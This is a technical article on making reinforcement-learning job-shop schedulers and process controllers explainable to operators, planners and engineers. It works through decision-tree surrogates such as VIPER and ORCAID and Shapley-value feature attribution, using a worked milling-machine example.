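# Explaining learned scheduling and control decisions to operators, planners and engineers in industry

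## What learned schedulers and controllers decide, and who must act on their decisions

A learned scheduler or controller is a program that uses a rule learned in training, usually called a policy, to choose the next job for a machine or the next setting for a valve or heater. The policy maps the current state of the shop or plant to an action. In most recent systems it is a neural network, and a reader can learn almost nothing from its numerical weights. Engineers mostly train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The shop floor receives an instruction, such as "run job B next", without a reason. Someone must then accept, change or override it, and that person is generally responsible for the result.

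### Scheduling jobs and controlling processes

A job shop is a factory in which every job follows its own route through the machines. Each job consists of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for some length of time. The job shop scheduling problem is to order the operations on every machine to meet a goal, for example finishing the last job as early as possible. Ten jobs waiting at one machine can run in about 3.6 million orders, and the order chosen determines when work reaches the next machine. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that an efficient algorithm for the general problem is extremely unlikely to exist. Large factories also face uncertainty, because machines break down and rush orders arrive after the planner has finished the schedule.

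Shops therefore rely on dispatching rules, which are simple ways of choosing the next job when a machine comes free. *Reinforcement Learning in Production Planning and Control* (Farwick and Schwede, 2025) lists the common ones as first-in-first-out, earliest due date, shortest processing time and longest processing time. A planner can quickly check any of these against the queue, but each rule ignores nearly everything else happening in the shop.

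*Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026), a review of 196 studies, distinguishes dispatching from scheduling, which sets a timetable in advance. Most of the learned systems it covers do dispatching. In some of them, the policy picks which dispatching rule to apply in the current state instead of picking a job directly. In one study, this approach beat composite rules in 83.7% of test instances.

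In process industries such as oil, chemicals, paper and cement, controllers manage flows and temperatures rather than the queues of a job shop. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. The controller changes the coolant flow or the reactant feed, the process moves to a new state, and the controller acts again. Because of disturbances, the new state is not always the expected one.

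Plants stack such controllers in layers. The bottom layer, regulatory control, holds each variable at its target, the setpoint. Most controllers in this layer are PID controllers, which make corrections based on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. A layer above changes the setpoints for economic reasons, for instance when electricity prices change. Learned policies can work in either layer. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes policies that tune an existing controller from policies that control the process directly. Tuning keeps a controller that the engineers already understand, so there is less to explain.

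### How training produces a policy

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In scheduling, the state typically holds machine status, queue lengths, processing times and due dates. Farwick and Schwede found designs with anywhere from four to 210 input features. The choice of features limits every later explanation. If the planner knows that a customer's truck will be two hours late but the state has no field for trucks, the delay played no part in the decision, and an explanation that cites it as a reason is false.

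The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over a run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. (Process engineers often write the same thing as a cost to minimise.) The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and letting the policy carry on as usual afterwards. Q-learning, one of the oldest training methods, estimates the Q-values of the best policy by correcting a running guess after every step. Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, give the update as

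Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Once the estimates are good, the policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other methods adjust the policy network directly, and some of those train a value estimate alongside it, so not every policy comes with Q-values that an engineer can inspect.

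Someone has to write the reward that a learned scheduler is trained on. In Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review, the most common objective was makespan, the time until the last job is finished. It was the sole objective in 59 cases and one of several in another 33. Lateness against due dates was the next most common. Of the 93 designs with several objectives, 81% combined them in a weighted sum. Those weights express the company's priorities, but a planner on the shop floor may never have seen them.

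### A decision at a milling machine

At 10:00 a milling machine is free and set up for job B, which takes 20 minutes and is due at 13:00. Job A takes 30 minutes and is due at 11:00. Switching the machine from B to A takes 40 minutes, and so does switching it back. The learned scheduler runs B first, and the planner asks why job A must wait when it is due earlier.

| | B first (the policy's choice) | A first |
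|---|---|---|
| First job runs | B, 10:00–10:20 | A, 10:40–11:10 |
| Second job runs | A, 11:00–11:30 | B, 11:50–12:10 |
| Changeover time | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Lateness of A | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Machine done | 11:30 | 12:10 |

Job A is late and job B is on time whichever goes first. The earliest-due-date rule would have sent A first. The shortest-processing-time rule would have sent B first, as the policy did, but this match does not mean the policy follows that rule in general.

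Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each minute the machine is busy or in changeover and one for each minute a job is late, with no discounting. Running B first loses 20 points immediately and another 100 afterwards, for 40 minutes of changeover, 30 of milling and 30 of lateness, so the Q-value of B is −120. Starting with A loses 80 points (70 machine minutes and 10 minutes of lateness) and then 60 more to switch back and run B, so the Q-value of A is −140, 20 points lower than B's.

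If each late minute instead loses three points, B first scores −180 and A first scores −160, so the urgent job goes first. The two options tie when the penalty for a late minute is exactly twice the penalty for a machine minute. "Because of the changeover" is therefore a true but incomplete answer to the planner, since the choice also depends on a lateness penalty that someone set months ago. A real policy would be even harder to explain. Its Q-values, if it has any, are estimates from many simulated shifts in which other jobs kept arriving, and some of them will be wrong.

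### Who has to act, and how fast

*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) sorts plant staff by time pressure and expertise. XAI means explainable artificial intelligence, and most of the paper's authors worked for ABB, which makes automation systems. Operators run the process in real time from a control room. They must respond quickly to short-term problems, so an explanation that takes five minutes to read is useless to them while a tank is filling. They are also responsible for safe running and product quality, and their knowledge often comes from years in one particular plant.

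Process and automation engineers, by contrast, usually deal with quality or efficiency problems over a longer horizon, have a strong theoretical background, and may watch several plants at once. They have time to spend an afternoon studying a policy. They also have broader responsibility, since they must answer for whether the design is sound and whether the policy should be running at all.

Planners make the schedule, repair it when something breaks, and answer for delivery dates and machine use. When a milling machine's schedule is in dispute, the planner has perhaps a few minutes to decide, because the machine stands idle until then. The authority to intervene is separate from access to the software. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a review whose current version covers work up to August 2026, distinguishes the organisational rights to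 specify, release and change a schedule from the technical question of which component fixes its content. A plant can have a highly autonomous scheduler and still require a planner to approve every schedule.

Kotriwala and colleagues expect that in most industrial uses machine learning will recommend actions, and a human will decide and remain responsible. They note that operators are known to switch off model-predictive control, an established method that optimises the next moves using an explicit model of the process, when they lose confidence in it. They predict that operators will do the same with learned models that come without explanations. This is plausible, but they present it as a thesis that needs testing, and operators can also lose confidence in a controller because it performs badly.

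### What there is to explain

The planner at 10:00 needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision and answers a question like "Why B now?" The engineer who must approve the policy before it goes live needs a global explanation, which covers the policy's behaviour across states and answers questions like "When does this policy let an urgent job wait?" Even many local explanations don't quite provide this, because the next state may fall outside all of them.

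Much of the evidence on explanation in industry concerns predictions rather than either kind of question about a policy. The applications that Kotriwala and colleagues list include fault diagnosis, forecasts of process upsets and predictive maintenance, where a model estimates, for instance, that a pump is about to fail. Staff can compare such a forecast with what happens to the pump. They can't check a decision this way, because once B has run first, nobody can observe what would have happened that morning if A had gone first. Decisions also need a different kind of explanation. An account of the inputs may be enough to explain a prediction, but whether an action is good depends on its consequences, here a second changeover at 11:10 that does not appear in the state at 10:00.

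Other evidence deals with schedules from an optimiser, a program that searches for the best schedule under a written objective and constraints. The planner can test the question fairly directly by forcing A to go first, solving again and comparing the two schedules. Given enough time, some optimisers can also prove that no better schedule exists for the problem as stated, which a learned dispatching policy cannot do.

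Many systems combine a learned part with a solver, and Liu and colleagues note that the solver's guarantee then covers only the choices the learned part leaves open. In one design they describe, a network's predictions fix the order of jobs on each machine and an optimiser sets the timing. Applied to the milling machine, that optimiser could show why A cannot start before 11:00 once B has gone first, but not why B went first, which is what the planner asked.

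### How far this has reached real plants

Once trained, a policy produces decisions quickly. In Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review, one learned system made a production plan in 84 seconds, while a conventional search method took three hours. Another study reported total costs 5% below those of experienced planners' past decisions. But about 87% of the studies used simulation with synthetic data, around 10% used real industrial data, and only about 3% connected a policy to a physical testbed. None showed a policy controlling a live production system on its own over sustained operation.

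Liu and colleagues' review documents four cases of learned scheduling in routine use: assembly planning at Lenovo, photolithography (the step that prints circuit patterns on chips), naphtha cracking, and scheduling in a chip factory. This is compatible with Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review, which covered papers from 2018 to 2024 and reserved its top grade for autonomous closed-loop control. Learned output often passes through people or other software before it reaches the shop floor. *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the learned system replaced manual scheduling on all 43 assembly lines of the company's largest laptop factory, where planners still review its schedules and modify them by hand. The photolithography system, in use for a year, computed learned and rule-based schedules in parallel and selected between them. These four cases can't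 be used to estimate how common the practice is, because Liu and colleagues chose their library for what it could show and companies need not publish what they run.

Process control looks similar, with most of the 62 studies that Paz Ramos and Busboom reviewed using only simulation. Of those studies, 51.6% concerned control and 20.9% scheduling. Bloor and colleagues report the same persistent gap between simulation and practice, and suspect the cause is how much trial and error many algorithms need.

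Exceptions include a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials in Japan, which has run under a learned controller for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the controller's vendor. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment in a research factory's energy system and expects further technical, organisational and economic obstacles in production plants. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2026) that it remains unclear when a learned controller is a suitable alternative to a conventional one.

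Few planners or operators have worked with a learned policy for long, so there is not yet enough experience to settle the debate over what they need.

### Five answers to the planner

One view is that engineers should train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the policy, so that the planner can read a rule such as "if the changeover takes over 30 minutes and the urgent job is less than an hour late, keep the current setup". Another is that they should score how much each input affected the choice and report, for example, that the changeover time counted most towards choosing B and A's due date counted against it. A third is that they should answer the planner's "why not A?" by simulating the schedule with A first and showing how the result differs from the policy's choice, for example 20 fewer late minutes but 40 more machine minutes. Some researchers distrust explanations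 added afterwards and would make the policy itself readable, as a short program or formula. Others doubt that the planner needs reasons and would put the effort into testing the policy, limiting what it may do and keeping a way to switch it off.

The disagreement is partly about what people in plants can use in the time they have, and partly about fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. A decision tree short enough for the planner to read at 10:00 may get this decision wrong. The hardest disagreement is over whether explanations improve decisions at all. Mayerhoff and Schmidt want evaluations to record override rates, workload and trust as well as throughput and lateness. An override rate alone would not settle the question, because the planner should overrule the policy if A's customer charges heavily for every late minute, but otherwise let B run. A good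 explanation would help the planner tell these cases apart, while a merely persuasive one would lead the planner to accept B in both.

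## The case for approximating the policy with a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a policy, most often a decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, 34 of which fit a surrogate to a trained policy. Half of those used a decision tree, and the others used graphs, programs, rules or equations.

A tree for the milling machine could be as small as this:

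```
Does the urgent job need a changeover of more than 30 minutes?
├─ no  → run the urgent job
└─ yes → Would it be less than 60 minutes late if it waited?
         ├─ yes → keep the current setup
         └─ no  → switch to the urgent job
```

At 10:00 the changeover takes 40 minutes and job A would be 30 minutes late, so the tree leads to "keep the current setup" and job B runs first, which matches the policy's decision. The tree's three end points are called leaves, and the tests and leaves together are called nodes, so this tree has five nodes.

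### What a tree offers a plant

The main advantage of a tree is that it covers every state. The planner at 10:00 follows one path through it, but the engineer who must approve the policy can read all the paths and look for those where an urgent job waits. Here there is only one such path, and it includes a figure of 60 minutes. If that is too long for a particular customer, the engineer and the planner can debate the figure.

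Plants already use rules like those in a decision tree. A dispatching rule fits on one line, and a stock clerk who reorders when fewer than ten parts remain is using a tree with one test. An engineer can enter a tree into an ordinary control system as if-then statements, without machine learning software. Körner, Pasterk and colleagues (2025) add in *Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments* that the tree shows which inputs matter. An input that appears in none of the tests has no effect on the tree's choices, so the engineer can ask whether the plant needs to measure it.

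The third advantage is that software can check a tree before anyone uses it. A tree divides the possible states into regions, one per leaf, and assigns one action to each. A program can confirm that the tree never starts a job while the wrong tool is in the machine just by checking each leaf. A neural network has no list of regions short enough to check this way.

### How VIPER fits the tree

The best-known way of getting a tree out of a policy is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works as follows:

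1. Run the trained network in the simulator, and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight for how much the choice matters there, and draw a training set in which the heavier states turn up more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to that set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time.
4. Let the tree run the simulator, and record the states it gets into.
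5. Label those states with the actions the network would have taken, and add them to all the earlier data.
6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

Steps 4 and 5 come from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an older method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. These steps solve a problem that arises when a tree is fitted only to states recorded while the network runs the shop. Suppose the network keeps the milling machine's queue below five jobs, so all the recorded states have short queues. A tree fitted to them makes a few poor choices, the queue grows to nine, and the tree has to act in states for which it has no examples. Its choices get worse, and the queue gets longer. A tree can therefore agree with the network on 98% of the states the network reaches and still run the shop badly.

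DAgger runs the tree in simulation so that it gets into this trouble, and records what the network would have done in each state. The next tree is then trained with examples of how to clear long queues. This requires a simulator and a network that can be queried in any state, but a plant that trained its policy by reinforcement learning generally has both. The tree will also copy the network's mistakes. If the network rarely encountered a queue of nine in training, its action in that state may be poor.

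The weights in step 2 are what VIPER adds. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return to expect if the network makes its own choice in s, and the minimum runs over the available actions. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. At 10:00 the Q-values were −120 for B and −140 for A, so the weight is 20. If two nearly identical jobs were waiting and the order changed the return by one point, the weight would be 1, and the state would turn up a twentieth as often in the training set. A small tree has few tests to spend, and the weights direct them to the states where a wrong choice is expensive.

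The two-test tree above would make one of these serious mistakes if job A had been due at 10:20. Job A would be 70 minutes late if it waited, so the tree leads to "switch". Under the reward used so far, which deducts one point per machine minute and one per late minute, running B first scores −160 and running A first scores −180. Switching brings A forward by only 20 minutes, however late it already is, and adds 40 minutes of changeover. Most planners would probably find the tree's rule sensible, but an accurate policy would not follow it. A state like this one, with a weight of 20, would push the next round of fitting to correct the rule.

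Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which an unweighted method, which only counts how often an imitator agrees with the best policy, would prefer the worse of two imitators. The one it would prefer matches the best policy in all but one of the states on its route but collects no reward. The other differs from the best policy almost everywhere and collects nearly the full reward.

The VIPER paper also proves that if a run lasts T steps and the average weighted error in training is ε, the imitator's return falls short of the network's by at most about T × ε. The equivalent bound for DAgger is also multiplied by the largest loss in return that one wrong action can cause, which can itself grow with T when a single mistake ruins the rest of the run. But the VIPER proof doesn't cover decision trees, because they aren't the kind of learner it requires. VIPER uses the same weights when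 training trees, without a guarantee that they will have the same effect.

In experiments on the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967.

The formula can overweight states in shops with many jobs waiting. If nine choices are about equally good and the tenth is terrible, the state gets a heavy weight, although the tree would rarely pick the tenth and choosing among the other nine makes little difference. VIPER also needs Q-values, which not every policy has. Without them, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. This is a reasonable substitute only if the network assigns much higher probability to some actions than others in states where mistakes are serious.

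### Finding a fault before the tree runs

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER mainly for checking policies, and their clearest demonstration is a simplified Pong in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in simulation. They then gave the tree and the game's equations to a program that searches for logical contradictions, and used it to look for a starting state that leads to a miss. The program found that if the ball starts close to the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and fail to reach it.

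They repaired the fault either by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the affected states or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the program proved that the tree never loses, and each of these checks took about five seconds. An engineer could routinely make the first kind of repair to a dispatching tree, but there is no comparable way to edit one decision in a neural network.

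The network did not miss from that starting state, so the tree's fault came from imperfect imitation. Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network has other faults. The proof therefore applies only to the tree, and a plant benefits from it only if the tree replaces the network instead of just explaining it.

Such proofs also need equations for how the system moves. There were none for the commercial version of Pong, so the only possible check was how far the inputs can change before the action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. A specialised tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had no answer for a fifth after an hour. In a job shop with random breakdowns and rush orders, nobody can prove that no order will ever be late. Checks on the tree alone, such as the one about the wrong tool, are still possible, and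 a safety engineer may want these most.

### Trees taken from shop-floor policies

Chip factories were an early target, because wafer lots return to the same machines many times and simple rules work poorly there. In *Explainable reinforcement learning in production control of job shop manufacturing system*, Kuhnle, May and colleagues (2022) wanted to make learned dispatching more plausible to production staff. They combined neural networks, for accuracy, with decision trees, for explanation, to produce heuristics that people can understand. They also wanted to use production experts' knowledge in designing the learning system. They tested the approach in a simulation of a real semiconductor production system.

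An earlier thesis, *Adaptive Order Dispatching based on Reinforcement Learning* (Kuhnle, 2020), describes policies trained for two scenarios from a semiconductor manufacturer, in which a dispatcher chooses the next lot to move and where to take it. In the first scenario, a policy rewarded for machine utilisation kept the machines busy 79.5% of the time, with an average wait of 96.3 time units. A policy rewarded for short waits cut the wait to 80.9 but let utilisation fall to 52.8%. From the networks alone, a production manager would see only these totals, whereas a tree for each could show what they do differently when a buffer fills up. But the highest utilisation in that scenario came from "nearest job first", a rule that needs no explanation, so it makes sense to extract a tree only after the policy has beaten the rules the plant already has.

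That condition held in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Multi-Objective Online Order Batching Problem* (2022). Beeks, Refaei Afshar and colleagues trained a policy to group orders into batches, and it beat the heuristics on both objectives in every scenario they tried. They then used a decision tree to infer the policy's rules.

Körner and colleagues describe their trees in the most detail. They simulated a small job shop, modelled on a bakery, that makes and sells three products. The products share some of the machines and sell for 1, 2 and 4 units of money. Customers arrive at random, in waves, and a sale is lost if the product is out of stock. Every few minutes, the policy starts making one product or none. Its 11 inputs cover the time of day, the stock of each product, how busy the machines are and what is already in production.

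They trained a small network with deep Q-learning and extracted trees with VIPER in ten rounds, starting from 100 simulated days. They changed one step of VIPER, giving the weights directly to the tree-fitting algorithm instead of drawing a weighted sample. The three scenarios produced very different trees.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the day | 5 hours | 14 hours | 14 hours |
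| Demand for products 1, 2 and 3 | 15, 15, 25 | 40, 25, 15 | 20, 15, 45 |
| Products lose value with age | no | yes | yes |
| Extracted tree | depth 11, 62 actions | depth 11, 48 constraints | 3 constraints on 2 inputs |
| Mean return (standard deviation) | 45.74 (4.75) | 80.05 (5.48) | 138.04 (12.43) |

The constraints are the tree's tests, and the 62 actions are its leaves. A depth of 11 means the longest path has eleven tests. The returns are not comparable across columns because demand differs.

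A reader can pick out the main rules in the trees. In scenario A, they are to favour products 2 and 3, make product 1 only at certain peak times, and stop when too much of one product is in progress. The rules for scenario C are simple enough for a shift supervisor to learn very quickly: make mostly product 3, the expensive one, and adjust to the stock of products 1 and 3.

Körner and colleagues report, using charts, that the trees match the network's return. If so, a shop like this one would lose little by running the tree instead of the network. The trees also beat the "expert" rules in 1,000 simulated runs, but those rules need a closer look because Körner and colleagues wrote them. The basic version starts a product when its stock falls below a threshold. The improved version raises output ahead of the busy hours, with timings found by simulation. Körner and colleagues argue that threshold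 rules are common in inventory planning and that tuning them step by step mimics what an expert would do.

This is reasonable, but it leaves out a refinement that the paper itself mentions, ranking products by profit. Product 3 earns 3.4 per unit after production costs and product 1 earns 0.7. Much of what the tree found in scenario C may be that product 3 is worth making, which anyone who runs a bakery would already know. The result is good evidence that the method finds a sound rule without expert help, but weak evidence that the rule beats an experienced planner, since no planner took part. Nobody outside the research team had to read the trees or make a decision with one.

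Körner and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes in the training data can produce a rather different tree. If a plant retrains its policy every few months, its planners could get a new set of rules each time, even where the network's behaviour had barely changed. Körner and colleagues suggest using random forests, in which many trees vote on the action. A forest would be more stable, but a planner can't follow a vote among a hundred trees.

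### Trees for valves and heaters

A dispatcher picks from a short list, and each leaf of a decision tree can hold one item from that list. An ordinary tree is less suited to controlling a valve, which can take any position, because each leaf holds a single fixed opening. If a coolant valve should open smoothly from 0% to 100% as a tank warms by 50 degrees, the tree can only approximate that ramp in fixed steps. It needs 50 leaves to stay within one percentage point of the ramp, for one input and one valve. Bastani and colleagues ran into this problem with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot used as a standard test. Their tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

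The tests in a tree are also a problem, because an ordinary test compares one input with one number, while many sensible rules compare two inputs with each other. At the milling machine, suppose job A will be late and job B on time whichever goes first, and a minute of machine time costs the same as a minute of lateness. Then B should go first whenever the changeover takes longer than job B. A tree limited to tests such as "is the changeover over 30 minutes?" and "does B take under 20 minutes?" needs a long series of them to approximate that one comparison.

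Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) deal with both difficulties in *ORCAID*. They use oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a number. For example, "changeover time minus the length of job B is greater than zero" is a single oblique test. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value, so one leaf is enough for the whole coolant ramp.

To find a good tilted test, the algorithm tries many random ones in parallel. It scores each by how well separate linear formulas fit the network's actions on either side, and refines the best one if the error is still too large. It then drops inputs that hardly affect the fit and merges neighbouring regions when one formula works for both. ORCAID runs these steps inside a DAgger loop, as VIPER does, but doesn't need Q-values.

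In the Mountain Car task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the method produced two rules that performed as well as the network. With position x and speed v scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one rule sets the push to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. The first value is always positive and the second always negative, so an engineer can see that the policy pushes one way in one region and the other way in the rest, and that the formulas set only the strength.

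Across nine simulated control tasks, ORCAID earned at least as much reward as the competing surrogates, except on the half-cheetah, where the shortfall was not statistically significant. Ordinary trees, refined by the same DAgger loop, did much worse and on some tasks earned less than 75% of the network's reward. Cubist, an older method that also attaches linear formulas to if-then rules, came closest to ORCAID, but its models were consistently larger. ORCAID takes longer to fit, about 30 minutes for the half-cheetah compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree, but this hardly matters because an engineer fits it only once per policy.

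Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. They mirrored a rule from one side of a symmetrical task and made the network follow it on the other side. On a double-pendulum balancing task, 38% of these attempts improved the network's return, by up to 5%, but none did on a reaching task. The method requires symmetry, which two identical production lines might have but a distillation column doesn't.

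There is less evidence on readability. Six language models scored the surrogates on 15 questions and rated ORCAID's rules above ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of people for future work. Process engineers might well find rules of this shape usable, because they already build controllers that switch between sets of linear gains as conditions change. Operators might find them harder, because they can understand "temperature above 80" immediately but would have to work out what "0.6 times temperature minus 0.5 times flow above 12" means. The tasks were balancing and movement problems with at most 17 inputs and six actions, and none came from a plant.

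### Whether anyone can read sixty leaves

Critics of surrogate trees can use the table above to argue that a tree with 62 leaves is too long to understand as a whole, even though each rule is readable. A planner in a hurry won't read it, and an engineer who reads all 62 rules will have forgotten the first by the time they reach the last.

The planner doesn't need the whole tree to understand one decision. Each decision follows one path, which has at most eleven tests in scenario A, and a screen can show just that path. Several tests on the path may concern the same input and can be combined. For example, "stock below 8" and "stock below 5" become "stock below 5". This helps the planner more than the engineer, who has to approve the other leaves too.

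Pruning simplifies a large tree after it has been fitted. The algorithm looks for branches whose leaves mostly agree on the action and replaces each such branch with a single leaf. If nine out of ten cases under a branch lead to "run B", the pruned tree runs B in all ten. Körner and colleagues used a version in which the cases keep their weights, so a branch where mistakes are serious is harder to remove. They expect pruning to raise the average return in some shops, since the finest distinctions in a large tree often reflect chance events in the simulated days it learned from.

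They set the pruning threshold at 0.8 for scenarios A and B to balance simplicity and performance, but they report no returns for the same trees before pruning, so the effect of pruning on returns in their bakery is unknown. The trees were still large after pruning, since the ones with 62 leaves and 48 tests are the pruned versions. Scenario C has a short tree because its problem is easy.

The best figures on how much performance a smaller tree loses come from Pong, where Bastani and colleagues limited the tree's depth instead of pruning it. Scores range from −21 to 21. The tree with a perfect score has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves. A tree with 64 leaves, about the size of the one for scenario A, scored 20, and the smallest tree that at least drew level with the opponent had 16 leaves. Going from 385 leaves to 64 therefore lowered the score by one point, and going from 64 to 16 lost most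 of the remaining points. On a pole-balancing task, by contrast, a tree with one test and two leaves had a perfect score.

This doesn't give a general rule for the number of leaves, but an engineer can find the right number for a particular shop by fitting trees of several sizes, running them on the same simulated shifts, and looking for the size below which the return drops sharply. Planners will read a tree with 15 leaves, but if the drop comes at 200, the plant has to choose between a tree that few people will read and one that performs worse. Some engineers will accept the worse performance. *Explainable production planning under partial observability in high-precision manufacturing* describes a project, using a different planning method, in which process engineers required explainability and the solution had to give up some performance to provide it.

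An average return can also hide what pruning removed. States that are rare in the training data, such as a breakdown during a rush order, have little effect on the average, so pruning can remove the branch that handles them almost unnoticed. Those are often the states an engineer most wants to ask about. The weights protect such a branch only if the network's Q-values are much lower for the wrong action, and those values may be unreliable because the network was also trained on few such states. Before approving a pruned tree, an engineer should therefore test it separately on breakdowns and rush orders, and restore branches by hand where it does badly.

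## The case for showing which inputs drove a decision

Feature attribution scores each input by how far it pushed the policy towards a decision. The trained network stays unchanged and keeps running the machine, so the plant doesn't have to give up performance to get a readable decision tree.

Attribution also works on networks that are hard to imitate with a simpler model. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* that decision trees can mimic simple policies, such as those with fewer than ten inputs and a single action. They add that a simple tree can be difficult or impossible to find for larger policies. Attribution only requires feeding inputs to the network and recording its output.

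For a plant, the best argument for attribution is probably that it lets engineers check whether a controller responds to the right physical signals. A compressor controller should respond mainly to air pressure. If the attribution scores show that it responds mainly to something else, the engineer has a reason not to deploy it, even if it did well in simulation.

### Dividing the credit for job B

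Most attribution in this field uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of three parties that hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can form a majority, so each of the three gets a third of the credit for passing a vote. When the method is used to explain a policy, the policy's inputs correspond to the parties and its output to the vote.

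Suppose the milling machine's network gives each waiting job a score and runs the job with the higher one, and that B scores 3 points more than A. (These points are on the network's own scale and are not minutes or Q-values.) To divide the 3 points between the inputs, the engineer needs the preference for B when the network has only some of them:

| Inputs known | Preference for B over A |
|---|---|
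| None | 0 |
| Set-up only | 5 |
| Due date only | −4 |
| Set-up and due date | 3 |

An input's contribution depends on which inputs are already known. If the set-up comes first, it raises the preference by 5, from 0 to 5. If it comes after the due date, it raises the preference by 7, from −4 to 3. Its Shapley value is the average, 6. The due date adds −4 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −3. The two values sum to 3, the preference to be explained.

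With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could arrive. The value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of inputs, C runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

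Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions. The values must sum to the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none. Two inputs that always add the same amount must get the same value, and an input that never adds anything must get zero. If a policy is a mix of two others, its values must be the same mix of theirs.

The planner learns that A's due date did affect the policy's decision, but that the set-up had twice as much influence. This is useful to someone who suspected the system ignored due dates. But the scores don't show that A will be 30 minutes late, what would happen if A went first, or how much earlier A's due date would have to be to change the decision. They also leave out the lateness penalty in the reward, because the penalty is not an input.

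The averaging also hides the effect of combining the inputs. Alone, the two inputs contribute 5 and −4, for a total of 1, but together they produce a preference of 3. The other 2 points come from the combination, and the method splits them equally between the inputs.

The example divides the gap between B's and A's scores among the inputs, because a high score for B might come from inputs that raise every job's score. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of the method for comparing actions in this way.

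### Estimating the scores for a large network

Two inputs form four groups, counting the empty one, but 36 inputs form about 69 billion. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating the values without trying every group. The most general version, KernelSHAP, treats the network as a sealed box:

1. Pick many groups of inputs at random to treat as known.
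2. For each group, keep the known inputs at their real values and fill in the rest from background data, a collection of other states.
3. Run the network on each filled-in state and record the output.
4. Fit a weighted linear formula that predicts the output from which inputs were known. Its coefficients are the SHAP values.

The values add up to the difference between this decision and the average output on the background data, which is called the baseline.

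Other methods use the network's internal structure to save time. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. Input x Gradient, which is not a Shapley method, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. It is fast, but it always gives a score of zero to an input whose value is zero, however much that input matters.

### Writing down what the scores should show

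*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) applies DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient to a learned scheduler for a large German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of part, which wait in a limited buffer until one of four final assembly stations needs them. The scheduler chooses which type to make next, in lots of 50. Its reward penalises set-up effort and criticality, which is the next day's demand for a part divided by how long its buffer stock will last.

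Fischer and colleagues complain that explanations of this kind are rarely falsifiable. If a chart ranks the buffer level first, an engineer can easily think of a reason, but the engineer could also explain a chart that ranked demand first, so neither chart tests the policy.

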